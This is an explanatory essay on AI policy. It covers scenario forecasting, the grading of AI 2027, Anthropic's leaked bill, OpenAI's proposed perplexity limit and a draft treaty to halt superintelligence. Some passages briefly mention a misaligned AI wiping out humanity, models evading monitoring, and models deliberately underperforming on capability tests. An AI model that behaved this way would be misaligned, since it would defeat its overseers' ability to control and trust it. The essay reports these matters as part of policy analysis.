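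The researchers assigned each person a scenario at random, so people had no reason to think their scenario was more likely than the others, but it still influenced their recommendations. An official who reads only *AI 2027* will probably start to favour whatever would help in that scenario, which is a good argument for giving officials several scenarios at once.

At the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose an investment strategy for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, before and after the exercise. The share of choices for the least flexible strategy, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 percent. Support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 percent.

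Phadnis and colleagues could not include a control group at any workshop, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. A day of conversation with other experts might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The third questionnaire also identified the flexible strategies, which may have influenced people's choices. The researchers analysed the 351 choices as if they were independent, although they came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest. Nobody knows whether the flexible choices were better, since the roads and ports are supposed to last for decades.

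### The record of *AI 2027*

These experiments tested ordinary scenarios about trade and politics. In AI, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made enough dated predictions for people to check. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was already known for "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that a reader who missed the publication date could take the 2021 scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That success is weaker evidence than it looks, because many people write scenarios and the ones that fail are soon forgotten. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because Kokotajlo was well known before he wrote it.

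The story begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks. By late 2025 OpenBrain has a model that is particularly good at helping with AI research, and each new model speeds up work on the next. China concentrates its AI research in one place and steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models. AI systems become better than any human programmer in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. When evidence emerges that OpenBrain's best system is misaligned, a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they keep using it, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other they slow down and regain control, which leaves a very small group with enormous power.

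In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They concluded that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| By mid-2025, the best model scores 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, up from 72 | The best model scored 74.5 percent |
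| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| Its valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI's was $500 billion in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were within about 2 months of each other |
| Agents are impressive but unreliable, and personal assistants struggle to catch on | Broadly correct |

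The software forecast was the clearest miss, as the actual gain was about a fifth of the one predicted. Other forecasters were also too optimistic about software. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a 2025 survey in which respondents expected 88 percent by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 81 percent. The respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half, whereas *AI 2027*'s forecast for OpenAI was close. The analysis is a useful comparison, but the AI Futures Project helped to write it, so it is not independent.

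Some readers objected to authors grading their own work. One asked how Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade a prediction about the leading company's advantage without saying which company was leading. The same reader noted that *AI 2027* predicted companies would update their models "frequently" but didn't define the word, and thought this deserved a B or B minus. The complaint is partly fair. The authors decided what counted as a success, and a verdict like "broadly accurate" is easy to earn. They also included descriptions of AI training that were already true when they published, though they admitted these were easy.

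But they don't seem to have chosen the numbers to flatter themselves. Seven of their fifteen numerical predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. The mean of all fifteen would have been 75 percent, and the median 84 percent. They averaged by category instead, which gave 58 to 66 percent, because they thought compute was a weaker indicator of how capable AI was becoming. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had originally published. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was at 66 percent of the pace on that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace their model had actually implied. Readers who made their own estimates got slightly higher figures. One said 75 to 80 percent, and another, who asked a ChatGPT model in March, got 70.

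There is much less evidence on the political predictions. The 2025 part of the story contains hardly any, and Lifland and Kokotajlo did not grade the large ones about 2026 and 2027, which cover Chinese centralisation, stolen weights and the committee's choice. The closest thing to a political result is the narrow gap between American companies, which counts against the story. In *AI 2027*, one company and the officials overseeing it decide whether to slow down. If three or four companies are within two months of each other, one committee can't make that decision for all of them. A good score on technology therefore isn't a reason to trust the same authors about how the American or Chinese government will behave in *AI 2040*.

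Even on technology, the February grade went out of date quickly, because the first eight months of a scenario about acceleration are a poor guide to the rest. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. One of the weak results behind the grade was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. It was weak partly because new evidence had led the authors to lower their estimate of the initial speed-up, and a member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh. *AI 2027* predicted a speed-up of 1.9 times by the end of 2026, and the group's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic was 1.7 times. These may not be quite the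 same measure, but the prediction that the rest of the scenario depends on now looks close to schedule.

### Which uses the evidence supports

The case for using scenarios to estimate likelihood is weak. People who have to give a probability should write it down before they read or write the story, then explain any change by pointing to something they learned. Asking about frequencies may also help. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* explains the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that the conjunction fallacy and similar errors can disappear when people think in frequencies. A reader could ask in how many of a hundred attempts the treaty would survive, and in how many of those it would also produce safe superintelligence. This wording makes it obvious that the second number can't be larger than the first.

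*The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviews scenario planning, expert judgement, statistical methods and prediction markets, and finds all of them problematic for anticipating rare events. Abandoning scenarios therefore wouldn't solve the problem, at least for events like the arrival of superintelligence. Officials choosing between a treaty and domestic rules, for example, may do better to ask only whether a probability is above or below the figure that would change their decision.

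There is more support for using scenarios to widen the range of futures people consider. The tournament results and the shift towards flexible investments both support this, as does a related use that Tetlock recommends. In a class published by Edge, he warned that scenarios about the future can make too many things seem probable, but said that imagining how the past could have gone differently reminds people how little they knew at the time. A government could do this with a recent crisis before deciding that the next one will be similar. The benefit depends on using several scenarios, because a single one mostly leads people to favour whatever fits it.

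None of these experiments measured whether writing a scenario helps people find flaws in a plan, which is the purpose of scenario scrutiny. The evidence that it helps comes from individual cases, such as the AI Futures Project's discovery that its own agreement needed verification technology that didn't exist. Such cases are more convincing here than they would be for forecasting, because anyone can check whether the technology exists without trusting the author's sense of what is likely. But they don't show that a scenario was the best way to find the flaw, and a simple checklist might do just as well in an afternoon. To compare scenarios with ordinary critiques, researchers could give two groups the same proposal and the same number of hours, assign one method to each group, and have outside experts count the real flaws each group found.

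## How should a proposal be published so that others can check it?

An author can test a proposal without publishing it by asking a few experts to look for flaws in a draft. This worked fairly well for Plan A, whose reviewers raised several of the main objections before anyone else could read it. But the author chooses the reviewers, decides which comments matter, and can ignore an objection without anyone knowing.

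Once a proposal is published, people the author would not have chosen can criticize it, including those who would have to live with the policy. For example, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law on 2 June 2026. Sixteen days later, Khan (2026) reviewed it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. Publication also gives rivals a definite proposal to improve on and leaves a record that anyone can later cite against the author.

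### The framework and the leaked bill

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for how governments should regulate the most powerful AI models. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These companies would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a summary of the results and engage an independent evaluator. In a shorter summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company wrote that it expected "vigorous debate".

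Anthropic took a definite position on state laws, opposing any override unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework. Reuters made this position the headline of its story, which ran in the Miami Herald as *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Anthropic was much less definite about how a government should block a dangerous model, and offered several options.

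On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Because those proposals were public, anyone could check this claim against the draft.

| Subject | June framework | October draft |
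| --- | --- | --- |
| State laws | Override them only with an equally strong federal law, and only on specific safety functions | Override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Evaluators | Set standards, explore licensing and perhaps assign evaluators at random | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | An agency, either directly or through a court | Only a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
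| Danger required | A significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |

The clearest conflict was about evaluators. In June, Anthropic had warned that companies might look for the least demanding evaluator. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) pointed out that the October draft set no standards for evaluators and gave the Commerce Department no power to set any later. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted the problem Anthropic had warned about, with evaluators competing to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

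Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also found a flaw in the draft's instructions to the court. Before blocking a model, the court would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but it wouldn't have to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

Other complaints were weaker, at least as evidence that Anthropic had been inconsistent. Anthropic had offered going through a court as one option in June, and the thresholds for deaths and damage came from California law. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, but it would override many of the same state laws. Hashim also thought Anthropic's draft was better than FRONTIER on company security and on the risks of automating AI research.

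Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within three days that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He said the new wording would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. He was also willing to reconsider the thresholds.

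Cimino mostly defended the court procedure, which he compared to how officials handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that workplace regulators can get a temporary order before notifying the employer. If so, the comparison supports stopping a dangerous model immediately and arguing about it afterwards.

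Anthropic conceded the most on state laws, where its June position had been the most definite. On blocking, it had published a list of options, so critics could fault its choice but couldn't accuse it of breaking a promise. An author who wants to be held to a proposal should therefore say which option they prefer, even if they would accept others.

On 7 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged mistakes and said his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said he had not read the draft. By then, outsiders had spent seven weeks comparing the draft with the framework, which they could do only because someone had given the draft to Politico.

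### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The suggested measure, perplexity, came from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI's chief scientist had published eight days earlier (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

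A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on through a test text of N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N.

A lower number means better predictions. Researchers also call this figure the pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well.

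overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 percent.

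He didn't say what the first limit should be, and he left the industry to agree on what companies must achieve before exceeding it. But he published his data and the assumption his proposal depends on, that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. Outsiders could test both, and they started the same day.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum in the formula is 90 for both. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 90/100, or 0.90. If the other splits it into 125, its log-perplexity is 90/125, or 0.72, so a shared limit of 0.80 would stop only the second model. The companies could fix this by testing on the same text and dividing the sum by the number of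 characters instead of tokens.

The same problem could distort OpenAI's own graph. The company changed how its models split text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported a concern that the figures might not correct for this change. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, though OpenAI had admitted that it tested on a small amount of text.

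Vladimir Ivanov tested the assumption on open-weight models. If prediction were all that mattered, models with the same perplexity would stay about equally capable over time. He found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that such models kept improving, about half as fast as the best open models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. A limit on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. He warned that this might not hold for the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit pushed the companies to improve them in other ways.

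On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki's essay in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the essay a valuable contribution and published the loss curve for Anthropic's models, though companies rarely share such curves. He also raised three objections, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, at 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a company could, at almost no cost, change its training in ways that worsen the loss without making the model weaker. Third, a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement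 learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also proposed tracking how capable fully trained models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions address his first objection better than his second, because companies can also make a model underperform on capability tests.

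Neither company has named a limit yet, but within two weeks the proposal had a second set of data, a test by an outsider and a list of extra measures. Pachocki's figures let people calculate what his proposal would do, whereas Anthropic's June framework had led to a debate about principles.

### Counting comments

Governments collect criticism on a much larger scale through formal consultations. In 2024 and 2025, independent experts wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how companies can comply with parts of the AI Act. The European Commission reported almost 1,000 participants at the opening meeting and close to 430 submissions to the first consultation. The experts then published three drafts and collected comments on each before the final version came out in July 2025.

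The text changed a lot during drafting. The third draft had sixteen commitments on safety and security for companies with the most powerful models, while the final code had ten. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the main risks these companies had to assess, but the third moved it to a list of additional risks they might consider. Civil society groups, which had also sent in comments, objected to that change.

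The consultation therefore changed the text, but it's hard to say how much influence any group had. The drafters explained their changes in general terms, so readers can't tell whether a commitment was removed because 200 people found it confusing or because one large company refused to sign.

It is even harder to tell whether public comments changed the American AI Action Plan. The White House received more than 10,000 comments in early 2025 and put them online, then published the plan in July. Anyone can search the comments for ideas that later appeared in the plan, but officials may have favoured those ideas already, and the plan doesn't explain which comments changed anything. A short list of changes, each with a reason and the comment that prompted it, would show more about a consultation than the number of people who took part.

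### What to publish

Most readers won't have time to reconstruct an author's reasoning, so the author should set out what others need in order to check it. The table uses a limit on perplexity as an example.

| What to publish | What it would mean for a perplexity limit |
| --- | --- |
| Actors and actions | Which companies adopt the limit, who measures their models, and who can make a company stop |
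| Load-bearing assumptions | New abilities come mainly from better prediction |
| Confidence in each main claim | For example, a 70 percent chance that no model within the limit can automate AI research |
| Branches in which actors refuse or cheat | A Chinese company never joins, or an American one worsens its score on purpose |
| The model and its inputs | The test text, the way of splitting it into tokens, and the score of every past model |
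| Signals that the plan is failing | Models with the same perplexity keep getting more capable |
| Interests and funding | Which company would reach the limit first, and which would gain |
| A dated log of changes | Each new version of the limit, with the reason for it |

Authors often state their confidence too vaguely. In the introduction to its framework, Anthropic says it is more confident about some parts than others, but it doesn't say there which ones. A critic can't tell from this whether they are attacking something the company considers essential or something it would happily drop. Even labelling each recommendation "fairly sure" or "mostly a guess" would help.

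Published inputs let critics do their own calculations. Tom Davidson could work out how quickly the AI race would restart under Plan A because the paper published its assumptions about compute growth. Ivanov measured perplexity on public models, so he didn't need OpenAI's inputs but couldn't be sure that his result applied to OpenAI.

If a statement of interests shows that a proposal's author sells the models a bill would regulate, readers know to look most carefully at the clauses about when a government can stop a sale. The statement won't settle whether the proposal is self-serving. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft read like a company putting its business first, while Cimino said it was meant to guard a substantial power against abuse, and both could be true.

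The log takes little effort to keep, and it discourages authors from quietly changing a proposal after criticism and then claiming that critics misread it. It also shows when a change came too late to be a response. Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development around the beginning of December, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its principles for legislation, including a speed limit and evaluators with the same sort of access as employees. Cimino had said in October that some of Amodei's ideas were still too new to put into a bill, so these principles may owe little to the backlash, and readers could check this in a log with dates and reasons.

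### When to hold something back

One risk of publishing a proposal is that people will reduce it to a slogan. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan replied that the other measurements mattered and that he was eager to work together. The press presented this as an argument about a speed limit. Lorica (2026) argued in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* against relying on one measure, which neither man had recommended, and Faisal (2026) reported Kaplan as saying that the brake wouldn't work in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. An author can't prevent this, but can at least write a one-sentence summary before others do and include the main condition in it.

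Public criticism can also make people defend positions they would have given up in private, as probably happened in the dispute between the AI Futures Project and Séb Krier. But it doesn't always do this. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive, yet the company promised changes almost at once. That may have been easier because it could present the changes as a return to what it had already published.

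Negotiators have a better reason for wanting privacy. Cimino said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation by the states or the federal government. A company that wants their votes may have to suggest wording it dislikes to see what they would give in return. If all these offers became public, the company's allies might punish it for an idea it would soon have dropped, and it would stop making offers.

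That justifies a few weeks of private discussion, but not keeping a bill secret until shortly before a vote. A draft that legislators start from already has influence, even if its authors call it a discussion document. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act released a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill in July, so sponsors can publish a text and still negotiate over it.

Some details would also help an adversary. A plan for inspecting data centres should admit that inspectors will miss some chips, but a list of the places they are least likely to look would mostly help someone hiding chips. Anthropic reasonably suggests that AI companies describe their security publicly in general terms and give the details to a government agency. It would also let companies redact trade secrets and dangerous information from their public reports, as long as they say what kind of information they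 removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how partial publication can work. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was to avoid speeding up other developers, and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

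Readers therefore know roughly what is missing and that an outside organisation has seen it, but they still have to trust METR's judgement because they can't repeat its reasoning. Anthropic's framework set a higher standard for companies' own risk reports: someone with only the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. METR's assessment probably wouldn't meet that standard. The reason for the redactions is also hard to evaluate, since information that would speed up a dangerous race would usually help a commercial rival too.

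Authors can best defend withholding details if they say what kind of information is missing and why, have an independent reviewer read it, and set a date for reconsidering. The date matters because the need for secrecy can pass quickly. Calvin, who had no inside information, strongly suspected that METR's unredacted report contained Anthropic's perplexity scores. If he was right, Anthropic withheld information as too sensitive in November and published some of it in December, after OpenAI had published first.

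## How can a reader without expertise judge a proposal?

Even a proposal with all its assumptions published can be hard to follow for someone who knows little about chips or treaties. Most readers can't judge whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre, but they can tell whether the plan gives anyone the job of looking and what happens if the owner refuses to let inspectors in. Anyone who reads New York's reporting law, for example, can notice that it sets no deadline for officials to review a report.

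The following procedure takes patience but no special knowledge:

1. Restate the proposal as who must do what, and by when.
2. Find the three assumptions it depends on most.
3. Change one actor's behaviour at a time, and look up what the proposal provides for.
4. Compare it with the best rival proposal and with doing nothing.
5. Find the strongest critic and read the reply.
6. Note who gains.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a good proposal to practise on. It has fifteen articles with comments on each, so a reader can look up what would happen in a particular case. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting AI development.

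### Who must do what

The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using the AI they already have. Its main provisions fit in a short table.

| Who | Must do what | By when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States and China | Form an Executive Council that decides by consensus | At the start |
| Every member government | Ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and report any above 10^22 before they begin | At the start |
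| Every member government | Move all clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of chips in 2025) into declared sites | Within 120 days |
| Every member government | Ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | No date |
| A new technical body | Coordinate the tracking of new chips from the factory onwards, and checks on how owners use them | No date |
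| A country that leaves | Give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips | During 12 months' notice |

The limit on training is strict. It is a hundredth of the amount at which New York's law begins to apply, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the limit.

Filling in the last column reveals an inconsistency. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and move every cluster of more than 16 chips, but the timetable in an appendix allows two years for finding those with 16 to 100. Scher and colleagues also give no date for signing. They sketch six stages, starting with joint declarations and early research on verification, but don't say how long any should take.

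They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up some useful AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets through inspections. It would also create some new opportunities for authoritarian government, though they think the present course is more dangerous in that respect too.

### The assumptions underneath

Authors often reveal their assumptions when they answer objections, so that part of a proposal is worth reading first. For each assumption, a reader can ask whether the plan would still work if that assumption were false.

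This treaty assumes that American and Chinese leaders will become frightened enough to sign it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 they weren't.

The treaty also assumes that dangerous AI will keep needing many specialised chips. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3^5 = 243, and a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could do what takes nearly 3,900 today. This is why the treaty bans research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues call the ban regrettable but necessary.

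The third assumption is that the treaty would start before existing models can do much to speed up AI research, which is why it mainly controls the training of new ones. That was reasonable in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues assessed the models then available. Now that AI appears to be speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, inspectors would have to check what people use existing models for, and the authors don't know how hard that would be. Under Article VII, owners must switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify. The treaty could still start, but people might lose much of the everyday AI it is meant to preserve.

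The authors also believe that alignment is too hard to solve quickly. If they are wrong, the treaty might work as intended and still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

### Three changes to the story

**China declines.** Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The treaty has no version for this case, and they write that any viable agreement needs both countries. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, and could impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb data centres. These measures might work against a small country opposed by both superpowers, but China makes some notable AI chips of its own, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power.

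A reader can conclude that this plan needs China's agreement, although some of the early stages, such as advance notice of large training runs, might still be negotiable if China refused the plan as a whole. People who study China's leadership are better placed to judge whether it would refuse.

Suppose China signs the treaty but hides a training site, and American intelligence later suspects it. The United States raises its concern, and China has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can request a "challenge inspection", which requires the host country to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and China is on the council, so China could block it. China must also approve the inspectors and agree to any formal finding that it broke the treaty.

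The United States could still impose sanctions. If it had what the treaty calls "credible evidence", it could even attack the site, and the council would review the attack afterwards. So China could block the steps that would establish the facts, but not the ones that might start a war. This is a serious flaw, even though refusing an inspection would look suspicious and countries outside the council have no such veto. A reader can find it just by following one accusation through Articles III, X, XI and XII. Letting either country order an inspection, within the treaty's limit of twenty a year in each country, would fix it, though both would worry about spying.

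A non-expert can't determine how much cheating would go unnoticed. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but it's unclear whether clusters of 1,000 are, and those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 1,000 chips could reach the banned amount of training in about twelve days. One such run wouldn't produce superintelligence, since they set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. A reader could ask an expert what a hidden cluster could achieve over several years.

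**AI progress slows.** The treaty has no end date and no clause for a slowdown. The technical body can test new models and propose looser limits, and members meet every three years to review how the treaty is working. But either the United States or China can veto a change. The head of the technical body can immediately tighten a limit for thirty days if waiting would be dangerous, but cannot relax one the same way.

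Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a several-year record of alignment researchers solving the problems they work on. These conditions are in the paper but not in the treaty, and they don't include slower AI progress. A government that benefited from the freeze could therefore prolong it after the danger had receded. But slower progress would also make the treaty easier to enforce, because the number of chips needed for dangerous AI would fall more slowly. A reader can work out both effects from the text but can't tell from it whether progress will slow, and recent evidence from Anthropic suggests it won't.

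### Rivals, critics and winners

The best-developed rival is Plan A. Its underlying idea is to have AI help solve alignment, which Scher and colleagues reject as "an irresponsible gamble". If their treaty collapsed, it would leave much less computing power for a renewed race than Plan A would, because the council can limit how many chips factories make. But a secret project would gain more from cheating under the treaty or Plan S than under Plan A.

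A fair comparison applies the same test to the treaty and Plan A. If a reader rejects the treaty because governments won't sign it, the same objection applies to Plan A, which doesn't expect governments to adopt its proposal either. A fair comparison also includes a scenario for doing nothing, since companies would keep building AI. Scher and colleagues expect that this would leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, if anyone could control it. A reader who doubts that can write down what they expect instead.

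Readers can judge a proposal better by finding one critic who shares the authors' main fear and one who doesn't. For the treaty paper, the first is the AI Futures Project, which also fears superintelligence but doubts that any agreement would last for decades. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, commented on earlier versions of the paper, so they know the proposal well. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty may not last as long as necessary, but reply that even five years might reduce the risk substantially, though perhaps not enough. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind would serve as the second critic. He was writing about Plan A, but his objection to comprehensive plans applies at least as strongly to a treaty that bans research.

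It takes some thought to see who would gain from the treaty. Companies could keep running the models they trained before it, including 50 to 100 that were already above the limit in mid-2025. They would lose the chance to build better ones, but newcomers couldn't legally train any as large as the biggest of these. The United States and China would gain a veto over what AI researchers everywhere may study. The institute doesn't sell AI, so it has no obvious commercial interest, but it has argued publicly for a halt and would be embarrassed if the danger turned out to be small.

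### Questions of fact and questions of value

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite the statement in the 2026 conference version of their paper. Scientists can judge whether a safety method works, but they have no special authority over whether the public should want superintelligence.

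Proposals often put both kinds of question into one sentence. When Scher and colleagues write that a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, the 10 percent is an estimate that evidence could change, while "unacceptable" is a judgement about how much people should give up to avoid the risk. A reader can agree with the judgement and doubt the number. Several other disputes about the treaty separate in the same way:

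| A reader needs experts to judge | A reader can judge without them |
| --- | --- |
| How small a hidden cluster inspectors could find | Whether it is worth letting foreign inspectors into data centres to find it |
| How much a research ban would slow AI | Whether governments should ban research at all |
| Which medical advances a halt would delay | How much delay is acceptable for a given reduction in risk |
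| Whether Chinese leaders would keep their word | Whether two governments should decide for everyone else |

The questions on the right still depend on facts. People can't sensibly decide how much delay to accept if they think a halt would switch off every chatbot.

### What ordinary people do with the question

Several groups have asked members of the public to study AI policy and discuss it at length. This demands more of participants than rating machine-written stories about a law, because they have to argue with each other. In a citizens' assembly, a small group chosen partly by lot writes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, organisers give a larger random sample of people briefing materials and time for discussion, and measure their opinions.

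The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered for the assembly. They picked 40 members with a weighted lottery that balanced age, sex, education and politics.

The lottery corrected some of the bias among the volunteers. People with higher education made up 44 percent of survey respondents and 49 percent of volunteers, but about 38 percent of the final group. The lottery could do less to correct for the nine in ten people who never replied. Because a university ran the survey, people who distrust universities may have been less likely to answer. Among those who did answer, 57 percent trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10 percent trusted technology companies.

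The members met for four days in November 2025. They spent the first day learning about AI, then chose the issues that mattered most to them and drafted twenty proposals, all without using AI. They asked for a federal AI office, help for people changing careers and labels for work made by humans. They also wanted limits on AI systems making decisions by themselves and the freedom for everyone not to use AI. These are mostly value judgements, which forty people can make as well as any expert. The survey took place before the assembly, so it can't measure how far members changed their minds.

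The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* was better designed to measure that. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. If only the participants' views shift, the discussion is a more likely cause than the news. The lab also published its briefing materials, so critics can check whether they favoured one side.

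Getting an authority to respond is harder. The Swiss assembly was organised by academics, not a government, and its members offered their proposals "in the hope that they will be well received". In Ireland, a parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly in its first report on AI, as one of 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, when its vice chair was still urging the government to set one up (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent citizens' assembly in Britain. Companies have been readier to take part. Stanford FSI describes a forum on AI agents that sends the public's conclusions to AI developers,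 including Meta. That may improve products, but a company can ignore any conclusion that would cost it money.

### When experts disagree

Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked about AI that outperforms humans at every task, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. That is a lot of worried researchers, but most respondents gave a lower figure. A reader who can't assess the technical arguments can still ask some useful questions about the people making them:

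- Does the question fall within their field? Someone who trains models may know what the models can do, but has no special insight into whether Beijing would accept inspectors.
- Have they made dated predictions that others could check, on this subject? The AI Futures Project's good record on technology says little about its judgement of governments.
- Do they admit costs and doubts? The long list of drawbacks in the treaty paper is a reason to take its authors more seriously.
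- Would their opponents accept their summary of the opposing view?
- Did the people who agree with them reach that view separately? Kokotajlo and Larsen share the institute's fear of superintelligence, but they also read its drafts. The same conclusion from a Chinese chip engineer would be stronger evidence.

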